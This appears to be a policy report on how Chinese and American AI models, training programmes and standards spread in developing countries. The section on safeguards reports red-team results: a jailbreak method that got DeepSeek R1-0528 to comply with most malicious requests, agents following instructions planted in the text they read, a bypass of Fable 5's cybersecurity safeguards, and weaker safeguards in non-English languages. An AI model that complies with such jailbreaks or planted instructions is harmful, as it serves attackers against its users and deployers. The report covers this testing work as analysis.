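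Microsoft (2026) estimated DeepSeek's share by country for the second half of 2025. It was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria, according to an Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando (2026). American services face restrictions in many of these places, so the figures mostly reflect a lack of alternatives. Republic World (2026) gives 11% to 14% for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, but the *Financial Times* reported 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe from Microsoft's data.

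Another reason the African estimates are uncertain is that Microsoft adjusts its usage data separately for mobile use, which matters most where people go online by phone and seldom use a Windows computer (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*). Phones also help explain DeepSeek's reach, since its use was often higher where Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers had made it the default chatbot. Using the chatbot that came with a phone doesn't necessarily mean choosing a Chinese AI model, let alone China's approach to regulating AI.

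Chinese companies lead in downloads. Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 up to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, gives these figures in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own total is more than 3 billion. CCPIT describes that as a cumulative count across all platforms, while *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes it as six months of downloads.

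Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so software that automatically fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads tracked in the report were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Downloads of Qwen models alone nearly matched that total in under eight months of 2026, and automated requests probably account for much of the growth.

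Derivatives, new models made by adapting an existing one, are better evidence that developers are building on a model. According to Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, developers had published 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times the number for Meta's Llama. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. They excluded repackaged copies and derivatives with five or fewer downloads.

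Chinese models also lead on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Among the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese ones handled 72.7% of the text by January 2026. Price is one reason. Sinolytics, a consultancy, lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million tokens of output and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 (a token is a word or part of one). The two models are not equally capable, so the 89-fold gap exaggerates the saving. Wang and Siler-Evans put typical Chinese prices at a sixth to a quarter of American ones, and noted that most people use free versions, so the price difference doesn't affect them.

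The download counts and the OpenRouter figures do not separate developing countries from rich ones. The country data mostly cover chatbots, where American companies are well ahead. Chinese companies lead in models that developers adapt, but the data on those models are global. Neither set of data is enough to support the claim that "the Global South runs on Chinese AI."

### National models on foreign foundations

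Training a large model from nothing costs far more than adapting one, so most national and regional projects start from somebody else's weights.

| Model | Developer | Foreign base |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 (2025) | AI Singapore, for Southeast Asian languages | Google's Gemma 3 in some versions, Alibaba's Qwen3 in others |
| Sahabat-AI (2024–25) | Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat | Google's Gemma 2, by way of an earlier SEA-LION, and Meta's Llama |
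| Sunflower (2025) | Sunbird AI, Uganda | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| N-ATLaS (2025) | Nigeria's government and the company Awarri | Meta's Llama 3 |
| Latam-GPT (2026) | A Latin American group led by Chile's CENIA | Meta's Llama 3.1 |

Three of the five projects use only American base models, although most new derivatives worldwide are now built on Chinese models. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since Llama was the usual starting point when several of these projects began. Projects that start today may well choose differently.

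SEA-LION has changed its base model repeatedly. AI Singapore trained the first version itself in 2023, moved to Llama 3 for the second, used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for the third, and then added Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It released a Gemma 3 version only months before the Qwen version, although news reports in late 2025 described the latter as Singapore dropping Meta for Alibaba. AI Singapore has its own collection of texts in Southeast Asian languages, which it can use to train whichever base model comes next, though switching still takes computing time and new testing.

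Local training also adds language ability that the original supplier didn't offer. Sunflower covers 31 Ugandan languages, and Sunbird reports that it understands most of them better than the leading commercial models do. For a health worker who speaks Lusoga, that may matter more than who trained the base model.

### Political censorship

Several tests have found that China's content rules affect models that people use abroad. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%.

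Downloading a model doesn't remove this censorship. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers. The models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI has an interest in this result, because its department runs the American AI Exports Program and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But Pan and Xu, who are academics, found a difference in the same direction.

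How much a model censors can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Peru using the model in Spanish would therefore encounter less censorship than a ministry in Beijing using it in Chinese. Moonshot AI has released newer models since, so these results may not apply to what a government would download today.

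Whether censorship survives local training depends on what the training is for. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Can Rager, David Bau and colleagues examined a smaller version in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) and found that the retraining had worked. But some of the refusals returned when they tested a copy that had been compressed to save memory. Users with cheap hardware are the most likely to need compressed copies, so a public agency should test the compressed version it will run.

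The same researchers found Chinese censorship in a model with an American base. DeepSeek had trained a copy of Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and the copy had picked up R1's political refusals along with its reasoning. Knowing who trained a model's base is therefore not enough to know whose political choices the model contains.

Sunbird and AI Singapore trained their Qwen-based models to improve language skills, not to correct Qwen's account of Chinese politics. Some of Qwen's censorship has probably survived in English and Chinese. It is much harder to guess how Sunflower would answer a question about Tiananmen Square in Luganda, and Sunbird's tests of language ability aren't enough to tell.

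For users of a public service in Kampala, it would matter far more if a Chinese model avoided questions about protests in Uganda than about Tiananmen Square, which few of them will ask about. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) suggests that Chinese models might censor content about the right to protest wherever people use them, but cites no test. The tests by CAISI and by Pan and Xu mostly concerned subjects sensitive in China, so they can't confirm this. A useful test would ask Qwen3, Sunflower and an American model about Ugandan elections and Kenyan demonstrations, in English and in local languages.

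Political training can also have side effects on unrelated work. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases under normal conditions. When a request for industrial control software mentioned that the system was in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an unintended effect of training than deliberate sabotage.

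### Safeguards, languages and American bias

CAISI also tested how well DeepSeek's models resisted misuse. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. They also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software on a user's behalf, by planting malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

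That second result would matter to a ministry that lets an agent read citizens' emails, because an attacker could plant instructions in an email. But the gap may partly reflect protections that suppliers add to hosted models, since three of the four American models in CAISI's evaluation were hosted.

Safeguards also tend to be weaker outside the major languages. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was far more likely to answer dangerous requests in languages such as Zulu than in English. The gap has since narrowed. In 2025, Singapore, Kenya, Japan and other members of an international network of AI safety institutes tested one European and one American open-weight model in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards were usually only slightly weaker outside English, and were least effective against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

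*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested models and safety filters in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. The filters did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English, particularly on cases that depended on local culture, such as an insult that an outsider would miss. A supplier that translates its English test questions won't find these failures. A national developer that trains a model to speak a new language doesn't automatically teach it what to refuse in that language.

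American models have biases of their own, though fewer of these seem to come from government rules. An early study by Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) found that the values in OpenAI models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham asked an OpenAI model more than 20 million times to choose between places on questions such as where people are smarter. The model tended to favour rich Western places and put most African countries near the bottom.

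Such a bias could do more harm in a developing country's public services than a refusal to discuss Chinese history. A system that helps assess scholarship or loan applications might mark people down for where they live without anyone noticing, whereas users can see a refusal. Qwen and DeepSeek probably share some of this bias, because they were also trained on large amounts of English text.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

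On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using them, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in how the United States uses export controls on AI.

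The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed, saying that weaker models already available to the public could do the same things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

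The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected cybersecurity partners. Access to it returned first for a group of American organisations. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to others, including partners abroad.

Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The service passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. A programmer in Accra may get weaker answers to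 some routine questions because of a negotiation in which Ghana had no part. The government thus affected how a hosted model behaves in other countries without any of those countries changing a law.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order damaged the American export programme by showing buyers how quickly Washington could cut them off. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance sent foreign customers looking for other suppliers, and expects a similar loss of trust. As evidence of demand for independence, Kerry notes that 46 countries are funding about 135 national AI projects. But those governments had reasons to want their own AI long before June, and the figure doesn't measure how many changed course because of the order.

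The practical damage was probably small for most ministries. Anthropic's other models kept working, and few public services would have depended on Fable 5 three days after its release. A longer order covering older models would be far more serious, and the US government has shown that it can act without notice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Countries under American sanctions have long had to manage without many American services, and the June order made a similar loss easier for other governments to imagine.

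Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback for times when hosted systems are unavailable, and they would have worked as one in June. But a model can only serve as a fallback if the government has already installed it, tested it and found the chips to run it.

### Do open weights spread norms or independence?

*China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian government-funded research institute MP-IDSA, makes the strongest claim for Chinese influence through open weights. It argues that exported technology carries "ideological norms, values and biases", and that wide use of Chinese models creates dependence while presenting China as a leader in AI governance. Others see the same models as a way to escape dependence. In UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, the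 internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman describes countries considering national AI based on Chinese open-source code because they worry about relying on American platforms.

The first claim is right about some of a model's answers. Chinese political censorship remains in the weights when a model is supplied to another country, and it can pass into other models trained on that model's output. A national developer that never checks for this censorship will probably leave some of it in place, and so will the schools and newspapers that use the developer's model. The effect is narrower than "ideological norms" suggests, because the measured differences are concentrated on Chinese politics and can be much smaller in languages other than Chinese.

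There is much less evidence that these models change a government's rules. MP-IDSA concedes that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines took Chinese digital technology but drew on their own political traditions, the EU and the UN when they regulated it. Basu also finds that developing countries use Chinese AI products selectively without endorsing China's approach to governance. A model's refusal to discuss Taiwan gives a legislator no reason to require security assessments for chatbots. China's government may gain goodwill from free models, but that is an effect on its reputation, not on other countries' rules. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that China's diplomacy has much influence on which chatbot people choose.

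The second claim holds up well against the risk of withdrawal. Neither Alibaba nor China's government can switch off Sunflower, and AI Singapore's changes of base model suggest that a competent team can leave a supplier when it wants to. Independence is weaker over the longer term, because a downloaded model soon becomes outdated and the recipient depends on somebody publishing the next one. Alibaba has already chosen not to release some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, for download. If Chinese companies stopped publishing good weights, national developers could turn to Google, Meta or Nvidia, but they would still depend on a foreign company's decision to publish.

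Control over a downloaded model's content depends on staff. A well-staffed team can find and remove unwanted refusals, as Perplexity did. A small ministry may run the model as downloaded. It would then not depend on the supplier's servers, but the model would still reflect nearly all of the supplier's choices.

Governments that seek independence may be paying less attention to safety. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* observes that debates about AI sovereignty in many emerging economies focus on dependence and market power and seldom address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks. The June order began as an attempt to keep a powerful model from helping attackers. A government that responds to the order by replacing Claude with a downloaded model will be safe from a sudden American cutoff but will have to guard against misuse on its own.

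## Training for officials, engineers and regulators

Guarding a downloaded model against misuse takes trained staff. Every major supplier offers training, but the effect a course could have depends on what it teaches.

Technical training covers skills that work with any supplier's technology, such as cleaning data or testing a model. It makes a country less dependent on its supplier, so it may well reduce that supplier's influence in the long run. Product training teaches people to use one system, which makes that system more useful but also makes it harder to switch to another. Training in law and policy covers how governments control AI. Of the three, it can lead most directly to new rules, provided that the people who attend have some say in writing them.

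### China's plan and its workshops

China set out its offer in September 2024, two months after the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the subject. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) contains ten actions:

1. Build AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries.
2. Cooperate on AI models and their use in areas such as health care, farming and manufacturing.
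3. Apply AI to green development, climate change and biodiversity.
4. Set up an international platform for capacity building, with exchanges between companies and open-source communities.
5. Hold short and medium-term training programmes and share teaching materials.
6. Expand cooperation on human resources, including ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.
7. Improve public understanding of AI, with particular attention to the digital rights of women and children.
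8. Develop language and data resources and reduce discrimination in AI.
9. Improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of global data.
10. Coordinate AI strategies and exchange policies, including practices for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

Only the sixth action has a number and a deadline. China says it "will hold" the courses in the fifth and sixth actions, but says it is "ready to" carry out the other eight.

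The tenth action is the most likely to affect another country's rules. The plan's wording covers policy exchanges that teach regulators skills useful under almost any AI law, such as how to check a chatbot for dangerous advice. It also covers exchanges that teach parts of China's own regulatory model, such as how China makes companies file details of their algorithms.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the plan at a UN meeting. Wang (2024) said in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* that China and the UN Secretariat had already held a first workshop in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries. He said it had "produced good outcomes" but did not name any. A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China had organised "multiple" training programmes, so it is unclear whether the government was on course for ten. A Fudan University researcher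 wrote for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026) that China had launched more courses in 2026 for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries.

President Xi Jinping made a larger promise in July 2026, when he said China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). If China divided the places evenly among about 130 countries, each would get seven or eight a year. That might cover everyone who works on AI policy in a small island state, but in Indonesia it would reach very few civil servants. Xi did not say how many places would go to regulators rather than engineers, or how long the courses would last.

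Xi also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Forecasters will have to learn to use MAZU, so some of the resulting training will probably be product training, which could save lives in a flood without changing any country's AI law.

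Chinese planners have linked training to governance more directly elsewhere. Point 12 of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers training together with mutual recognition of safety tests, under which one country accepts another's results. Recognition is easier if testers in both countries have learned the same methods, so a technical course could help establish a shared standard. A further plan in July 2026 called for capacity building in AI governance. But CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan also called on countries to develop approaches suited to their own circumstances. Officials on such a course may study mostly Chinese examples without anyone asking them to copy Chinese law.

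### The Tech Prosperity Corps

The main American government programme sends teachers abroad instead of inviting officials to the United States. The Peace Corps, which has placed volunteers in developing countries since 1961, launched the Tech Prosperity Corps in February 2026. The Peace Corps (2026) said the new volunteers will help people use American AI in farming, education, health and economic development.

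A placement lasts 12 to 27 months, including three months of training in the host country. According to the Peace Corps' *Tech Prosperity Corps* web page, volunteers should have a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or comparable experience, but do not need to have studied computer science. Professionals at partner companies will mentor them, and experienced technologists can help online for 5 to 15 hours a week.

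A country can get these volunteers only if it already hosts the Peace Corps, buys AI through the American AI Exports Program and asks for help. The White House announced the scheme in India, which has not hosted Peace Corps volunteers since the 1970s and so would not qualify without a new agreement.

In the agency's example, a country buys an AI system that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and reviews diagnoses. Volunteers would fit the system into a hospital's routine, train the staff and help adapt it to the local language. This is mostly product training, but the volunteers would also help develop "appropriate data and privacy protocols". A hospital's rules for patient records could therefore come partly from a young American working with an American supplier, without any change in national law. If the host country has a data protection law, the volunteer would have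 to learn it first.

In another example, volunteers would help an education ministry work out where AI tools would be most useful, "informing the applications procured". This looks like a conflict of interest, because the placement exists to support American products. The volunteers earn no commission, but the Peace Corps mentions jobs with the companies that develop the products as one option after service.

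In Bloomberg Law's *US Plans Peace Corps Revamp to Gain Edge in AI Over China* (2026), an American official said openly that the Peace Corps programme would steer countries towards American hardware and software and away from Chinese technology. Meicen Sun, a University of Illinois researcher, called the recruits "on-the-ground promoters" in a comment republished in MIT FutureTech's *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations* (2026). In *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies* (2026), Cravens calls the scheme "corporate shilling" and asks where its guidelines for ethical AI use are. The critics are right that the programme is tied to sales. But a clinic that has already bought a system is better off with someone who can make it work, and for many poor clinics the alternative is software that nobody uses.

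The official quoted by Bloomberg Law expected the programme to send as many as 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years. Xi's figure was also 5,000, but it referred to people receiving training rather than people providing it. If each American taught 20 people, the programme would reach 100,000.

It is doubtful that the Peace Corps can grow that fast. In September 2025, it had 3,322 volunteers across all its programmes in 60 countries. In its 2027 budget request, it set a goal of 8,000 volunteers by 2030 but planned to cut spending on overseas posts from $147.5 million to $143 million. A volunteer who supports an AI system may also cost more to supervise than one who teaches English, although partner companies might share that work.

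No deployment had been publicly reported by early December 2026, and the timetable makes an early one unlikely. The Peace Corps had said that service could begin as early as autumn 2026, but placements depend on sales, and the Commerce Department chose its first export packages only on 16 November. Volunteers normally leave six to twelve months after applying, so someone who applied on 16 November would finish training and start work between August 2027 and February 2028. Transferring volunteers already abroad would be quicker.

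### What the United States stopped teaching

The older American programmes dealt more with policy. USAID, now closed, had a Responsible AI programme and others on human rights and policy frameworks. In January 2026 Okolo described their future as uncertain. AI Connect, which the State Department ran with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had held no events since November 2024. ProICT, which lent consultants to telecom ministries, was no longer active. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed diplomats and experts from its digital policy bureau, which left the status of a partnership on connectivity and cybersecurity unclear.

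These programmes were small. Okolo counts $15 million announced for AI capacity building, then $33 million through a now-defunct partnership with technology companies. But they reached the people who write rules, while the Tech Prosperity Corps will mainly work with people who use products. The United States wants other countries to adopt its approach to AI governance but has dropped the courses best suited to explaining it. Okolo recommends funding training for local auditors and regulators, and arranging exchanges between them and NIST, the US standards agency.

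American companies teach on a much larger scale. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft promised to train one million South Africans in AI and digital skills by 2026. A course for a million people has to be short and mostly online, so it works well for introducing people to AI tools but not for training regulators. It may also leave many participants more comfortable with Microsoft's products than with anyone else's.

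### UN courses and readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, often starts with an assessment instead of a course. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a country's laws, society, economy, scientific and educational capacity, and technical infrastructure. A local team collects evidence and consults ministries, companies and civil society, then publishes a report with recommendations. More than 60 countries had begun or completed an assessment by 2025.

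The process teaches officials about their own country, which a seminar in Shanghai cannot easily do, but its questions also reflect a view of what good governance includes. UNESCO designed it to help governments apply its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. A government that answers "no" to a question about oversight therefore learns what UNESCO thinks it should have. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted the recommendation, so many governments had at least accepted this view in principle.

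When Chile published a new AI policy and introduced an AI bill in May 2024, UNESCO announced that the country had followed its recommendations. Chile had completed a readiness assessment, but its bill also used risk categories similar to the EU's, and the government had its own policy work to draw on. UNESCO's claim should be examined as closely as a claim that a Chinese seminar led to a law.

The ITU offers shorter courses to many more people. In January 2025 it launched the AI Skills Coalition, an online training program that aimed to reach 10,000 people by the end of the year. The ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) also planned courses for government officials. The UNDP separately assesses how ready countries are to use AI in public services. Amazon and Microsoft were among the coalition's early contributors, so a UN-labeled course may include a company's teaching materials.

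The UN is also trying to connect national training centres through a network that would share trainers, computing power and data, which a UN advisory body proposed in 2024. It is now called the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The network had received at least 20 nominations by July 2026, but that does not mean any centre is already teaching through it. If it works, an official from Zambia might be able to compare courses in several countries, which would weaken any one host's control over the examples officials learn from. But if each centre keeps its own syllabus, it will be hard to tell from a centre's membership which rules it teaches.

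### What earlier Chinese training taught

The best evidence about the content of Chinese courses for officials predates the current AI programmes. In *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, Niva Yau analysed 1,691 files from China's Ministry of Commerce describing 795 training programmes for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had moved teaching online. Yau found that the courses presented China's economic success as a product of its authoritarian politics, and that even courses on practical subjects included such lessons. Participants also had to report on their earlier dealings with other countries in the same field, which gave China information about its rivals.

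The files are strong evidence of what the Chinese government wanted to teach, because they were administrative documents and not publicity. They do not show what the officials believed afterwards. An official in Lusaka who watched an online lecture about the Communist Party may have been more interested in the part about farm machinery.

Huawei's courses had narrower aims. Henry Tugendhat did fieldwork in Kenya and Nigeria for *Connection issues* (2021) to find out how much knowledge the company's African training centres passed on. The centres taught people to operate and maintain Huawei's equipment, but did much less to help them develop their own technology. These skills were useful to telephone companies when their networks failed, and the training also gave Huawei a larger pool of technicians who knew its products. The findings suggest that a supplier can train thousands of people and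 still leave the country almost as dependent as before.

AI courses might transfer more technical skill than courses on mobile networks, because an engineer can download and modify an open-weight model but cannot easily take apart a network. This depends on the syllabus, since a week of learning to prompt one company's chatbot will not prepare anyone to retrain a model.

### Seminars and cybersecurity laws

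Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, made the best-known claim that Chinese training changes laws. In *Freedom on the Net 2018*, it reported that Chinese officials had held training or seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it assessed. A two-week seminar in 2017 on managing cyberspace included a visit to a company that sold tools for monitoring public opinion.

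Vietnamese officials attended a Chinese course in April 2017, and in June 2018 Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. The evidence on Uganda and Tanzania is thinner. Freedom House wrote that Chinese companies and officials had become more active in both countries before they passed restrictive laws, but it did not link either law to a particular seminar. It also acknowledged that what happens at the seminars is not always clear.

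The order of events does not show that the courses caused the laws, because all three governments were already restricting the internet. Vietnam had required some websites and social networks to keep a server in the country since 2013. Tanzania passed a strict cybercrime law in 2015, and Uganda blocked social media during its 2016 election. The governments may have planned the laws before anyone went on the courses, just as Latin American governments may have planned their economic policies before they sent economics students to Chicago.

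The similarity between the Vietnamese and Chinese laws is better evidence, but it mainly suggests that Vietnam's drafters used China's text. China had adopted its law in November 2016, so the drafters could have read it in Hanoi without the course. China may have influenced Vietnam's law even if the course made no difference.

Coincidence is also likely when so many countries attend. Freedom House counted at least 17 countries that approved or proposed restrictions on online media in the name of fighting "fake news" and online manipulation. If attendance had no connection with such measures, 36/65 of those countries, or about nine, would still be expected to have attended a Chinese course, so nine such cases would not be evidence of influence.

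Some officials looked to China as a model. In 2017 a Tanzanian deputy minister, Edwin Ngonyani, told a meeting with Chinese officials that China had replaced foreign social media with safe sites of its own, and that Tanzania had not yet reached that point. Such remarks make it plausible that contact with China gave some governments ideas or confidence, but they do not show that a training course led to any clause in a law.

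### What a good evaluation would measure

Suppliers of current AI courses mostly report inputs. Wang counted participating countries, Xi promised training places, and the ITU set a target for the number of learners. None of these figures measures whether a trained official tested a system, changed a contract or drafted a rule.

Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues measured the effect of teaching on policy in a large experiment in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research on reminder letters for taxpayers, and the invitation made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters later. Because the choice was random, the invited mayors were no keener on the policy beforehand than the others, which avoids the problem that undermines the seminar evidence. But a mayor can send letters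 without asking parliament, so passing an AI law would be a much harder test.

A supplier with more applicants than places could do something similar by drawing lots among the qualified ones. The number of participants needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share that would adopt a practice without the course and p₂ the share that would adopt it with the course. The 7.84 reflects the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 20% of ministries would start testing AI systems before use without any training, and a course raises that to 30%. The evaluator would need about 290 ministries in each group, with one applicant from each. China's 1,000 places a year would be enough for that.

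National laws are harder to study this way because there are too few countries. With 130 countries split evenly, the same method could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 42%, but would probably miss anything smaller. A course that caused five countries to change their laws would be a considerable success for its host but would barely show up in the statistics. Researchers studying laws will have to rely on drafts and interviews instead.

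The right measure also depends on the kind of training. A year after a technical course, an evaluator could ask participants to find faults in a model they have never used. For product training, the evaluator could time participants on the supplier's system and on a rival's, since a large difference would mean that the course had made it harder to switch. For a policy course, the evaluator should record participants' views and current drafts before they leave, then later check whether they still work on AI and what they have proposed. A recipient government could do much of this itself at little cost, even if the supplier won't take part.

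## Technical standards

Officials who return from a training course to write an AI tender will rarely draft its technical requirements from scratch, because it is quicker to cite a standard that engineers elsewhere have already agreed on. The people who draft such a standard can therefore affect a country's rules without dealing with its parliament.

### From a draft to a rule

Three formal international bodies publish standards: the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Many industry groups also write digital standards, as The Geneva Observer's *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) describes. A text from one of the formal bodies usually becomes a national rule in four steps:

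1. **Drafting.** A company, institute or government proposes a topic, and volunteers write the text. Most are engineers whose employers pay for their time and travel. The editor decides what goes into the first draft, and everyone else has to argue for changes.
2. **International adoption.** At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies vote. A text passes if two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. At the ITU, most technical texts take a fast route, on which an expert group agrees the text and it passes if nobody raises a serious objection within about four weeks. Texts with policy implications take a slower route, on which governments decide and a single government can block approval.
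3. **National adoption.** The country's standards body reviews the text and publishes it under a national number, often without changing a word.
4. **Use.** A ministry writes the standard into a tender, or a regulator cites it in a regulation, and compliance becomes compulsory. If the regulation cites the standard without a date, later versions may apply automatically, so foreign drafters can change the country's rules without a new vote in its parliament.

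ITU standards matter most where the national standards body has few specialists. India's standards body can assemble a committee of local engineers to examine a draft on AI testing and rewrite the parts that do not suit the country. A body with two people covering all of information technology may only be able to accept the draft or ignore it. ITU standards are also free to download, while ISO charges for most of its standards. Telecom ministries already send delegates to the ITU to negotiate radio frequencies.

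Richard Wingfield, then a lawyer at the human rights group Global Partners Digital, said in the Financial Times article *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves. This is an expert's impression, not a count of laws. The ITU also links some of its help to its standards. One programme offers governments in developing countries data, computing power and software tools so that they can "take actions aligned with ITU standards".

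### What trade rules require

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give governments a legal reason to use international standards. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that sets compulsory technical requirements for products must base them on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. A safety rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU over the duty to use international standards. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard let sellers of other species use the name with a label such as "Pacific sardines".

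The obligation has limited force for AI. It covers goods such as cameras and servers, but a hosted chatbot is usually a service. It also excludes the specifications that governments write for their own purchases. A separate WTO agreement on procurement requires its members to use international standards in tenders, but few developing countries have joined it. Developing countries can also decline international standards that do not suit their development needs. A ministry with someone who can write a better standard can therefore usually reject an ITU one without breaking WTO rules.

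The WTO has no fixed list of bodies whose texts count as international standards. The United States has long argued that texts from industry-led organisations can qualify if they are developed through an open, consensus-based process. American companies have strong influence in those organisations, so the argument affects whose standards get the legal advantage.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

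In November 2017 the ITU registered a proposed standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. One of the proposal's two editors, Yuan Zhang, worked for China Telecom. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported from leaked documents that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and other surveillance. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), China has long sought standards that match how Chinese products already work, to give its companies a head start. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* included critics' objections that the face-recognition draft went beyond technical specifications and into policy on how to use the technology.

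That objection changed the draft's approval process. According to the entry for ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), the draft moved to the slower approval route in March 2020, and the group agreed to stop work on it in April 2021. The slower route let any government that disliked the draft block it, which may be why its supporters gave up.

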